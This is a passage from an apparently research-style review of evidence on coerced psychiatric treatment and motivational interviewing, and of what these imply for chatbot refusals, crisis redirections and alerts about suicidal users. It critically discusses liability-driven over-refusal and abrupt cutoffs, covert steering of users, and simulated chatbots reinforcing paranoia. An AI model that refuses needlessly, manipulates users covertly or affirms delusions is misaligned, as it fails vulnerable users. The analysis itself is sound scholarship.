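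To reduce selection bias, Jordan and McNiel weighted the data to make the two groups more alike and adjusted for established predictors of suicidal behaviour. The link with suicide attempts was about as strong among patients who had arrived without recent self-harm or suicidal thoughts as among those who had them. This counts somewhat against the objection that families and doctors put the most pressure on the most suicidal patients, who would be more likely to attempt suicide anyway.

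Still, a modest unmeasured difference between the groups would be enough to produce an effect of this size. Someone whose family threatens to call the police may have worse relationships at home than someone whose family talks them into going, and that could put them at higher risk. Herrera-Imbroda and colleagues found that perceived coercion was not linked to suicidal thoughts or attempts over five years, or to readmission or everyday functioning. But with 111 patients they could easily have missed an increase as small as the American one, and they measured how patients felt about restraint and medication on the ward, not about their admission.

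### Going back for treatment

The evidence mostly suggests that feeling coerced doesn't put patients off treatment, so if it does lead to suicide attempts, it probably does so in some other way. Rain and colleagues used data from the same project as Jordan and McNiel, and counted patients as adherent if they went to at least three-quarters of their prescribed sessions. Patients with high coercion scores were as adherent as patients with low scores at all five interviews during the year. They were also just as likely to take their medication as prescribed. Adjusting for their background characteristics didn't change the result.

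These figures are self-reported, and patients who avoid clinics may avoid researchers too. Of the 1,136 people who joined the project, 185 missed the first follow-up interview. A British study of 100 patients is less open to this problem because the researchers took information on later engagement from case notes and clinicians. Over ten months, perceived coercion did not predict who stayed in touch with services. In the later of the two Irish projects, engagement after a year was also no lower among involuntary patients, or among voluntary patients who had felt coerced, than among the other voluntary patients, but only 58% of the original participants took part at that point.

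Rain and colleagues mention one study of 59 patients in which those who felt coerced were less likely to take medication and use services. But the studies that found no difference were larger and had consistent results, so feeling coerced probably doesn't cause many patients to leave treatment. The Allegheny County study found no sign that family rifts explained the harm there, though it could test for a loss of trust only indirectly.

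In the earlier Irish study, however, a fifth of the 81 involuntary patients said before leaving hospital that they would not use mental health services voluntarily again, and these patients tended to have experienced less procedural justice. A year later, engagement with services was associated with patients' insight into their illness but not with procedural justice. Some patients presumably calmed down or found that they needed help after all, and others may have gone back because a relative insisted. Patients' stated intentions are therefore an uncertain guide to whether they will use services.

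### Staying away and staying silent

Researchers recruited participants for these follow-up studies from hospital wards, so they could not count anyone who had avoided asking for help in the first place. Attendance is also a crude measure of trust, because a patient can go to every appointment and never mention what got them admitted last time.

*Does fear of coercion keep people away from mental health treatment?* (Swartz et al., 2003) surveyed 104 people with schizophrenia and related disorders and 85 mental health professionals. Of the patients, 36% said that fear of coerced treatment had been a barrier to seeking help. But 81% of the professionals disagreed that compulsory treatment in the community deters people from seeking voluntary treatment later, and 78% thought that legal pressure made their patients with schizophrenia more likely to stay in treatment.

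Both groups could be right about what they had seen, since clinicians meet the patients who come back and seldom hear from those who decided not to. The patients' answers gave the clinicians some support on community treatment orders, because people who had been under an order were no more likely than others to report this fear. When Swartz and colleagues considered all the factors together, only having ever been hospitalized involuntarily and having recently been warned about what could happen if they didn't keep up their treatment were still associated with this fear.

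The finding about warnings matters because anyone can give a warning without legal power. But clinicians and relatives probably give more warnings to people who are already avoiding treatment, so the reluctance might explain the warnings. The survey also measured reluctance only once and did not record whether people went without care.

Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth*, interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalized involuntarily at least once. Three-quarters said the experience had damaged their trust, and this included being unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings. Some hid these feelings from clinicians they continued to see, a form of avoidance that attendance figures would miss. They described hospital as more like punishment than treatment, with judgmental staff, and said it had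 not given them the help they needed.

Others in the group had more mixed views of their stay and reported large indirect benefits. Their families became more supportive and less judgmental, and it was easier to get care. We can't tell from an interview study of this size how common either reaction is. We also can't know what these young people would have disclosed if they had never been admitted, since many people who have never been admitted hide suicidal thoughts too.

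Distrust can keep people away even from help they would control. *The Idea of Not Having to Prove Anything* is about a scheme that lets adolescents admit themselves to hospital for a short stay when they feel they need it. One of them, given the name Olivia, said she did not trust the psychiatric service enough to have signed up. Others thought staff assumed the worst about them. Their distrust came from earlier care, and the option of admitting themselves was not enough to overcome it.

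How an admission begins also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. For *In their voices*, Tan and Li interviewed 25 adolescents who had been hospitalized involuntarily because they were suicidal. They found that police involvement was counterproductive, whereas time with empathetic staff helped the adolescents recover and learn to cope. In a Cleveland survey, however, patients brought to hospital by police were more likely than others to say they would now be open about thoughts of self-harm and about drug use. Police had brought in only 17 patients, so this could be a fluke.

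That survey, *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* (Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues, 2019), is one of the few attempts to count both the people who become more secretive and those who become more open. Of the current and recent inpatients who answered, 36% said they were now less likely to tell their psychiatric provider about thoughts of harming themselves, and another 36% said they were more likely to. Aftab and colleagues emphasise the first figure, reasonably, because clinicians can't protect patients from dangers they don't know about. But since the two groups were the same size, the survey gives no reason to think that hospital makes patients more secretive on average.

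It is also weak evidence about compulsion, because 82% of these patients had wanted or agreed to their admission. Only 62 patients responded, and most of them got on well with their provider. On the inpatient ward, only 10 of the 167 patients who left during the survey filled in the form. Aftab and colleagues think openness would fall more among less trusting patients, which is plausible, but those patients did not respond to the survey.

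There is good reason to believe that some people hide suicidal feelings after being coerced, but very little evidence on how many do. There is even less evidence about people who have never been patients but have heard what happened to a friend, or who know that some crisis lines send help without the caller's consent. An AI company would also have difficulty detecting this kind of silence. If users stopped mentioning suicide because they learned that it leads to a refusal or a message to a relative, the company's own figures would show fewer users in crisis.

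## Motivational interviewing and resistance to being told to change

A clinician who doesn't want to frighten patients into silence can try persuasion, but people resist argument as well as force. Addiction counsellors have spent decades looking for ways of talking that provoke less resistance. The best known is *motivational interviewing*, in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. William Miller, an American psychologist, first described it in 1983 for working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick, a psychologist in Wales. Because the method consists entirely of talk, a chatbot can attempt all of it.

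### Why argument can backfire

Many people with a harmful habit are *ambivalent*, meaning that they want both to stop and to carry on. According to *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), more than half of smokers are ambivalent. They know that smoking is bad for them, but they like its effects and don't think much about it.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm coined the term *reactance* for the urge to defend a freedom that seems threatened. A teenager who had no plans to go out may suddenly want to when a parent forbids it. An ambivalent drinker already knows the arguments on both sides, so when a counsellor argues against drinking, the easiest way for him to defend his freedom is to argue for it. Miller also thought that people are influenced by what they hear themselves say. If so, a man who spends an hour defending his drinking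 may leave more attached to it than when he arrived.

Counsellors call what a client says in favour of changing *change talk*, and what he says in favour of staying the same *sustain talk*.

### Two conversations with the same drinker

Suppose a man tells a counsellor that he drinks six beers most evenings. His wife worries about it, but he has never missed a day's work.

A counsellor tells a man who drinks six beers a night that this is far too much, that he is risking his liver and his marriage, and that he needs to stop. The man answers that his father drank more and lived to 84. The counsellor says his father was lucky. The man says his job is stressful and beer is the only thing that helps him unwind. The counsellor may be right on every point, but the man has responded only by defending his drinking.

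A counsellor who uses motivational interviewing starts with an *open question*, one that the client can't answer with a yes or no. She might ask a man who drinks what he makes of his wife's worry. He says his wife exaggerates, though he did snap at the children last week after a few drinks. The counsellor responds to the second half of that answer with a *reflection*, a statement that gives back what the client has said. A simple reflection would restate that he was short with the children. A complex reflection adds a guess about what he means, for example that he wants to be a patient father and that beer sometimes gets in the way. If she has guessed wrong, he can correct her.

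He agrees, and mentions that he once gave up drinking for a month. The counsellor responds with an *affirmation*, which recognises a real strength or effort, by saying that a month without beer must have taken determination. She then asks his permission to explain how drinking at this level affects sleep and temper. If he says yes, she tells him briefly and asks what he thinks. Towards the end she gives a *summary* of what he has told her, which is that beer helps him unwind, he didn't like how he treated the children, and he has managed without it before. Then she asks what, if anything, he would like to do.

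In motivational interviewing, a counsellor doesn't push for a plan while her client is still mostly defending his drinking, because planning too early can drive people away from change. If he starts to argue, she takes that as a sign to adjust her approach, as recommended in *Motivational Interviewing*, a summary from NREPP, an American register of treatment programmes. If he decides to keep drinking, she tells him the choice is his.

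### Confrontation in the 1993 trial

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up. They randomly assigned participants to have it immediately with a confrontational counsellor, immediately with a client-centred counsellor, or after a period on a waiting list.

People who had the check-up right away reduced their drinking significantly more than people who were still waiting for it. Across the whole study, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down at one year, although by then no untreated group remained for comparison. The confrontational style also produced significantly more resistance. Because people were randomly assigned to a style, this is good evidence that a counsellor's manner can make people argue back, whatever their temperament.

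But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, so the trial doesn't show that confrontation makes people drink more. It also doesn't show that style is irrelevant, because with about 14 people in each group, it could have missed anything short of a very large difference.

People who cite the trial for that claim are relying on a different result, which Miller and colleagues found by coding recordings of the sessions. The more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. The correlation was 0.65, so confrontation was associated with about 42% of the variation in drinking. However, the researchers did not randomise the amount of confrontation within each style. A client who denies having a problem and doesn't intend to cut down gives a counsellor more to confront, and would probably drink more a year later with any counsellor.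 Confrontation was also the only counsellor behaviour that predicted drinking, and when researchers test several behaviours in a small sample, one may stand out by chance.

An earlier and even more striking correlation helped inspire the method. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes how Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver behaviour therapy for drinking, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking accounted for two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82). With only nine counsellors, one or two unusual ones could have strongly influenced this figure. Counsellors may also find it easier to show empathy towards clients who are doing well.

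### From the counsellor's words to the client's drinking

Miller and Rose proposed that skilful motivational interviewing leads clients to produce more change talk and less sustain talk, and that this shift then leads them to change their behaviour. They also proposed that the counsellor's empathy and general attitude help.

To test these ideas, researchers code recordings of sessions line by line. They count open questions, affirmations and reflections as consistent with motivational interviewing, and confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice as inconsistent. By this standard, a chatbot that brings up a crisis line unprompted is departing from the method.

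*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 of these studies, with 1,004 people in total. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies, with 3,025 people in total. Three-quarters of the samples in the 2018 paper were people who had not sought treatment, which makes its evidence more relevant to AI interventions, since users have not asked for those either.

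The evidence supports only part of the theory's first step. Counsellors who used more techniques consistent with motivational interviewing heard more change talk, with a correlation of 0.26 in the first analysis and 0.55 in the second. But in the second analysis they also heard more sustain talk (0.40), which should fall according to the theory. This is partly because longer sessions contain more techniques and more of both kinds of talk. When the researchers used proportions instead of totals, the share of consistent techniques had a correlation of only 0.11 with the share of change talk.

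Inconsistent techniques were weakly correlated with more sustain talk (0.07 in the first analysis and 0.16 in the second). This is about as close as these studies come to measuring reactance. Part of the correlation may also arise because counsellors start to argue or warn when a client resists change.

The second step is also only partly right. The amount of change talk did not predict whether people changed in either analysis, but sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.19. In the 2018 analysis, people with a larger share of change talk did somewhat better (0.16). *Temporal pathways of change*, a study of a counselling programme for harmful drinking in Goa, India, similarly found that less talk against changing, rather than more talk in favour of it, went with better drinking outcomes.

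By a rough estimate, a counsellor's technique could have almost no effect on drinking through changing what the client says. Multiplying the 2018 figures for the two steps gives 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02. The true effect may be larger, because most counsellors in these trials were good at the method. Their average empathy score was 4.3 out of 5, so the studies mainly compared good counselling with very good counselling. This may also explain why neither empathy nor the counsellor's general attitude predicted outcomes.

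It is also unclear whether sustain talk affects behaviour. A man who has firmly decided to keep drinking will probably say so and then keep drinking, and his words would predict his behaviour without influencing it. To find out, researchers would have to change how much sustain talk people produce and see whether their behaviour also changed.

Counsellors can change what people say. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports on 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When the counsellor asked about not taking medication, the patient's next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. After a question about both sides, the figures were 19% and 36%. We would expect roughly this pattern from people answering the question. Change talk is therefore a doubtful measure of progress, since a counsellor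 who asks only about the benefits of quitting will hear about them even from someone who has no plans to quit.

### Effects on drinking, drug use and eating disorders

Motivational interviewing might work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) combined 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. The most common format was a single session. The table gives the average difference in substance use in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

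| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48* | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14* | 0.07 | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09 | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Motivational interviewing is probably better than nothing for a while. An effect of 0.20 means about 58% of the people who got the counselling would do better than the average person who did not. Against other active treatments, there was no significant difference at any point. The long-term estimate for that comparison ranges from −0.07 to 0.13, so any advantage is likely to be tiny. In an older meta-analysis of 119 studies, published in 2010, Brad Lundahl and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average effect of 0.28 against weak comparisons and a non-significant 0.09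 against specific treatments.

The comparison groups received treatment close to what counsellors are taught to avoid in motivational interviewing. "Usual treatment" meant telling people their screening results, advising them to stop, and giving them educational material. A typical "active treatment" was an educational programme about drugs and alcohol. If advice and facts provoked enough reactance to keep people drinking, motivational interviewing should have easily outperformed these treatments. It didn't, perhaps because people can resent advice and still take some of it.

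The evidence is poor, though. Cochrane rated 69 of the 93 trials as having a high risk of bias and has moderate to no confidence in the results. Few studies checked whether counsellors were practising the method properly, so its supporters can also argue that many may not have been. That is reasonable, but less convincing because skilled counsellors in Magill's analyses did not have clearly better results than less skilled ones.

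There is also no good evidence that motivational interviewing makes people more willing to change. Compared with no treatment, its effect on readiness to change was 0.05, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.22. This result is disappointing for a method whose main purpose is to increase motivation, although only five trials measured readiness to change.

Motivational interventions appear to do little for patients with eating disorders, even though the case for them looks strong. Many patients don't want to recover, and those who are readier to change tend to improve more. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* (Fetahi, Søgaard and Sjögren, 2022) combined 13 randomised trials with 1,322 participants and found pooled effects close to zero on motivation, symptoms and body mass index. Five trials found an improvement in some aspect of motivation, but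 all five had a high risk of bias. None found an effect on weight.

Most of these patients were already in treatment, so the trials mainly tested whether motivational work adds anything to other care. The most encouraging result came from a trial of people who were not in treatment. Stephanie Cassin and colleagues gave women with binge eating disorder a self-help book, either alone or with one motivational session, and those who had the session binged significantly less often at every follow-up. Motivational interviewing relies on the reasons a person already has for changing. Many people who binge dislike doing it, but someone with anorexia may regard her thinness as an achievement and may have few such reasons.

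### Is it a covert way of steering people?

The counsellor in the example steered the man towards change. She followed up his remark about his children but not the one about his wife exaggerating, and she asked about his month without beer but not about his best night in the pub. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* calls the method "strategically goal-directed". The man may go home believing that he reached the conclusion by himself, whereas an honest argument would at least let him see what the counsellor wants and push back.

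In a 2009 article on what motivational interviewing is not, Miller and Rollnick denied that it tricks people into doing what they don't want to do. They argue that a counsellor can't create a motive that isn't there and can only help people act on their own reasons. In the 2013 edition of their textbook, they added compassion to the method's principles, partly because a salesperson could otherwise use the same techniques for profit. They also advise counsellors who have a personal stake in the result not to steer clients, and they recommend staying neutral on choices such as whether to have children or donate a kidney.

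The claim about motives is true but only partly answers the objection. Ambivalent people have real motives on both sides, so a counsellor who always strengthens the same side could change the outcome without inventing a motive. Openness is a better defence, because there is much less to object to if the counsellor says at the start that she would like to talk about cutting down and the man agrees. The small effects are also somewhat reassuring, since a technique that does about as well as an educational programme is unlikely to overpower anyone's will.

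The advice about personal stakes is harder for an AI company to follow, because the company may profit when users keep talking and may fear a lawsuit if one of them comes to harm. OpenAI's rule against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants also seems to count against quietly choosing which of a user's remarks to reflect back, unless the user knows the purpose of the conversation.

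### Language models as counsellors

Language models are good at writing the kinds of sentences that motivational interviewing calls for. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had ten models write a reply for each point in a transcript where the counsellor spoke, then rated the replies with a standard scoring system for human counsellors. All ten models were fair to good overall, and none confronted a client or broke the method's other prohibitions.

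Jha and colleagues then gave the three best models transcripts of 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of them and the psychiatrist on 7. The models' reflections were complex 96% of the time, compared with 39% for the psychiatrist's. The models used 27 to 46 words per reply, while the psychiatrist used 7.

In a separate test, two other psychiatrists tried to tell the models' replies from a human's in transcripts the researchers had written. They were right 56% of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts came from a model, so they would have done better by answering "AI" every time.

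The main limitation is that no patient read the models' replies. The researchers kept the patients' side of each conversation fixed, so the patient's lines always responded to what the psychiatrist had said. A model could score highly with a long, perceptive reflection that would have exasperated a real patient.

*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of design with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 154 sessions. An automated grader gave the model's replies an average of 0.72 out of 1 for suitability, with a negligible drop of about 0.01 over a session of average length. A more important difference appeared in the replies that least resembled the therapist's, where the model tended to offer more empathy and keep the conversation going when the therapist had asked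 a direct question or ended the session.

Ali and colleagues tested MIBot, a counsellor based on GPT-4o, with real smokers. They wrote its instructions with help from experienced clinicians. Early versions talked too much, made assumptions about how much the person smoked, and rushed into the subject before building rapport. The team revised the instructions to correct this and to delay planning until the smoker was producing less sustain talk. A second copy of the model checked each reply for possible harm, such as encouragement to smoke, and had MIBot rewrite any that failed.

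Researchers paid 106 smokers to talk to MIBot, a motivational interviewing chatbot, typically for about 19 minutes. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. Their rating of the importance of quitting rose by 0.5, and their readiness to quit did not change significantly. They rated MIBot's empathy at 42 out of 50, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study. An automated check classed 98% of MIBot's statements as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of high-quality human demonstrations.

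MIBot may have raised people's confidence, but the study had no control group, so it can't establish this. The researchers also selected smokers with low confidence from a larger pool of 159, and some of them would probably have scored higher a week later without it. Participants were paid, and may also have wanted to please the researchers. Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial comparing MIBot with a simpler digital programme, which would address most of these problems.

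There is little evidence on whether AI systems that use motivational interviewing change what people do. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies of such systems. All reported that the systems were practical and acceptable to users, but Jha and colleagues point out that only six checked whether the AI was following the method. In a related trial, *Bloom* (2025), 54 people used an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language model as a coach. Those with the coach came to believe more strongly in the benefits of exercise, enjoyed it more and were kinder to themselves about it, but they did not become more active than the others.

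The closest chatbot version of the 1993 trial used prewritten replies instead of a language model. He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, randomly assigned smokers to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing or to one that confronted them. The first asked about their reasons for quitting and reflected their answers back to them. The second expressed concern about their smoking, challenged their excuses and gave them facts and advice they hadn't asked for. The 229 people who finished were mostly young, light smokers, averaging 21 years old and about five cigarettes a day.

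Participants rated the gentler chatbot higher than the confrontational one on five-point scales for empathy (3.59 compared with 2.94) and satisfaction (3.85 compared with 3.41). But their intention to quit was similar after the two conversations, at 6.3 and 5.9 out of 10, and so was their confidence that they could resist smoking. However, an exploratory analysis found that intention rose more between the first and second sessions with the gentler chatbot. *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, a 2022 study by the same research group, found no significant difference between a motivational chatbot and a neutral one.

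In interviews, some users of the confrontational chatbot said they had felt coerced, though others found its facts useful, and several people across the two groups wished they had learned more. There was no sign that confrontation drove people away. Of those assigned to the confrontational chatbot, 18% were excluded from the final analysis for not completing the conversation and questionnaires, compared with 23% of those assigned to the gentler one. However, the participants were earning course credit, and someone using a chatbot at home has less reason to continue a conversation they dislike.

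## How far a chatbot's intervention resembles compulsory treatment

Some smokers in that trial felt coerced by a chatbot that had no power over them. So a conversation can feel like compulsion, but it may not have the same effects. A clinical result applies to chatbots only if whatever caused it is also present in a chat.

### What caused each clinical result

| Clinical result | Probable cause | Present in a refusal or redirection? | Present in an alert to someone else? |
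|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisation raised deaths and violent charges among judgment-call patients | Lost work and housing, and perhaps other causes | Not lost work or housing; the rest is unknown | Yes, if the alert ends in hospital |
| Community treatment orders added little to the same care | Many patients kept their appointments anyway | Unclear, and a chatbot can't secure extra services | Only if the alert leads to care |
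| Unwilling patients with anorexia regained weight | Months of specialist treatment | No | Only if the alert leads to such treatment |
| Patients who felt heard felt less coerced | Perhaps a fair process | Yes, if the user can respond | Yes, if the user has a say |
| Some patients hid suicidal thoughts after coercion | Fear of what disclosure leads to | Yes, but probably weaker | Yes |
| Confrontational counsellors met more resistance | People defending their freedom to choose | Yes | Probably |

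The most alarming result is that deaths by suicide or overdose nearly doubled among patients in Allegheny County whose cases were borderline. When ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can still go to work and sleep at home, so a refusal doesn't cause the loss of earnings and housing that may have contributed to those deaths. We therefore can't apply the increase in deaths to refusals.

A chatbot's refusal could still do harm, because lost earnings probably don't explain all the extra deaths. If some of the harm came from losing faith in people who were supposed to help, a refusal might have a similar but milder effect.

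An alert can lead to almost the same events that the county study measured. Officials at the county hotline approve 84% of requests for an evaluation, and physicians hospitalise 78% of the people they evaluate. If nearly everyone approved gets an evaluation, a call has roughly a two in three chance of ending in involuntary admission. Emanuel and colleagues report that police officers execute a warrant and hospital staff can then give medication without consent. An AI company's report might succeed less often than a relative's, because officials may turn down a caller who did not witness the behaviour. But once police execute the warrant, it may matter little who called, because the estimated harm did not seem to depend on whether the caller was a relative.

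We know less about alerts that end with an evaluation and no admission. Emanuel and colleagues compared strict and lenient officials, and also compared people whose cases the officials rejected with people whom physicians evaluated and released. Those who were evaluated and released did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Redirection looks more like what happened to the patients who went home. They could ignore their referral to outpatient care, just as a user can ignore a crisis line's number. They did better than comparable patients in hospital, but this doesn't show that the referral helped, since hardly anyone went home without one.

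### Which way the differences push

A chatbot can't restrain anyone, and users can easily leave. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that a dissatisfied user can issue new instructions or start a fresh conversation. The user can also switch to another company's system. An override is therefore less likely than detention in hospital to do either harm or good. The Maudsley unit had months to persuade its patients to eat, partly because the law stopped them from leaving.

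An intervention can fail completely if the user can easily leave. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that OpenAI suspended an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Eight months later, its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. That case concerned danger to others, but someone at risk of suicide could abandon a suspended account just as easily. Being able to leave also protects only people who have somewhere else to go, and some users turned to a chatbot because they had already lost their therapist.

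Chatbots usually deliver no treatment, which weakens the case for overriding a user because there is less benefit to set against any harm. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion of outside help. All the chatbots suggested help at first, but they asked what was getting in the way in only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 later replies that urged the user to seek it. A referral alone often achieves little. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide go on to call.

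A chatbot's intervention also gets little or no follow-up. Hospital staff can see how a patient is doing the next morning, but a company may learn nothing after the user closes the window. This too favours caution, because the company can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about.

A chatbot also has poor evidence about a user's capacity. Physicians in Allegheny County speak to the patient and to whoever reported them. Morrin (2026) warns in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people in very different mental states can write similar things, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. A chatbot can ask whether someone understands the consequences of a decision, but it can't examine the person. It will therefore override some people who are fine and miss others who are in danger. This favours interventions that do little harm when they are wrong, such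 as asking a direct question.

A large number of users multiplies a rule's good and bad effects equally. Roughly 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule that helped or harmed one in 10,000 of them would affect 120 people, though the effect would be too small for any individual clinician to notice.

A physician with bad judgment affects only their own patients, but a new model can change the rule for intervening for everyone who uses it. Nepal and colleagues tested two versions each of five chatbots, and in every case the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. But a company could also randomly assign users to two wordings of a refusal and compare the users' outcomes, which would be much easier to justify than randomising detention.

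Companies also face lawsuits and state regulation. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, agreed to settle several families' cases over teenagers' suicides. California and New York now require developers of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

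Fear of liability probably leads companies to refuse and refer too often. A family may sue over a conversation that came before a death, but someone who gives up on seeking help after a canned reply is unlikely to sue. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which the same fear led physicians to overtreat. A company's decision to intervene is therefore weak evidence that intervening is good for the user.

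### The case for restraint

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers make some chatbots avoid users in crisis mainly to limit the developers' liability. A teenager who talks about their distress for the first time and gets a standard hotline message may feel dismissed and not try again. Morrin adds that imposed or premature endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, and a lost connection can interrupt that improvement.

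If compulsory treatment can fail to help someone even with legal force, trained staff and a hospital bed, we should not expect much from a chatbot that overrides a person's wishes with text alone.

Much of this evidence is indirect. People may leave therapy early because it is already going badly, and Morrin accepts that none of the research proves any specific chatbot rule harmful. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a sudden cutoff may cause. They illustrate it with one anonymous social media post and present no outcome data. They accept that using a chatbot is not a therapeutic alliance, because it lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability.

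Ni and Yang identify one way a refusal could be worse than compulsion. A clinician can restrict a patient in a crisis and still maintain the relationship, whereas an automated cutoff ends the conversation and leaves the user alone.

Not intervening may also do harm, though people who argue for restraint tend to assume it is neutral. The alternative to hospital for the patients in Allegheny County was going home, whereas a chatbot user who gets no intervention continues the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

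The researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt various personas, including some that reinforced paranoia, and no real person took part, so the result is only a reason to take the danger seriously. But the clinical evidence against force does not justify a chatbot agreeing with a delusion. Kaveladze and colleagues themselves want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

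### Does a refusal coerce anyone?

A defender of refusals could say that the comparison is misplaced and that studies of people on locked wards are therefore irrelevant. A personal trainer who declines to write a crash diet has not forced the client to do anything. The client still has everything they had before and can ask someone else. A plain refusal also falls outside Szmukler and Appelbaum's hierarchy of pressures, because it involves no threat, inducement or legal order.

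This seems right for a single request from someone with other options. It is less clear when the chatbot sets a condition. Suppose a man has paid for a chatbot and talked to it every night for a year, and one evening it won't continue until he rings a crisis line. Under Szmukler and Appelbaum's test, this is a threat if he was entitled to count on the conversation, and an inducement if he wasn't. The terms of service may not entitle him to it, but he had reason to expect it after a year of nightly conversations.

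An action can harm people without coercing them. A village's only doctor coerces nobody by retiring, but some patients may go without care. The argument that refusals aren't coercive is a good reason not to treat a refusal as a small involuntary admission, but it doesn't show that refusals are harmless. It also doesn't apply to alerts, which take away the user's privacy and may lead other people to use force.

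### A duty to people who confide

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist. Her death raises the question of whether a chatbot should intervene when a user discloses such thoughts to it and to nobody else.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, looks for an answer in a California case. A patient told his doctors at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Today 29 American states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and another 17 permit it.

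Lior argues that courts could impose a narrow version of this duty on AI companies and sees reasons to extend it to self-harm. In a recent lawsuit that illustrates why, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's death, and that the company never restricted it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) observe in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that chatbots already function as mental health support for millions of people. This strengthens the case for a duty, because a company that profits from such use can't easily claim to be a bystander.

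But a duty to act helps only if someone can act effectively. In the Tarasoff case, the doctors did notify the campus police, who found the patient rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff. Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that a company with millions of users would raise many false alarms. A broad duty might also tempt companies to stop monitoring conversations so they could claim they hadn't known.

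People may also confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to tell anyone. If they came to expect it to alert someone, some might stop mentioning suicide, like the young people who hid suicidal feelings after an involuntary admission.

A company can meet much of its duty without overriding the user. Its chatbot can ask about the danger, keep talking and help the user work out whom they could bear to tell. Whether the company should also alert someone against the user's wishes depends largely on what such alerts achieve, which we can't work out from the moral argument.

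### How much weight the clinical evidence can bear

Unwilling patients with anorexia regained weight in treatment, but this is almost no evidence for letting a chatbot override a user's wishes when no treatment follows. We can be most confident about this conclusion because it requires no assumptions about how users react to chatbots.

The Allegheny County results should count moderately against alerts that are likely to end in the involuntary admission of an adult whose case for admission is borderline. The estimates are imprecise, but they concern nearly the same sequence of events. They are much less relevant to a message to a friend the user has chosen, which need not involve the police or a hospital.

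Evidence about threats, persuasion and being heard is weaker, but it is easier to apply to a chatbot because it mostly concerns how people talk to each other. It is strong enough to justify explaining a refusal and letting the user respond, since both have few downsides, but too weak to predict that either would prevent a suicide. The risk of frightening people into silence should count for more in doubtful cases than in a clear emergency.

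We can't learn from studies of compulsory treatment how many users a chatbot's refusals and redirections help or harm. To find out, researchers have to study people who have experienced these responses.

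## Refusing, redirecting and ending a conversation

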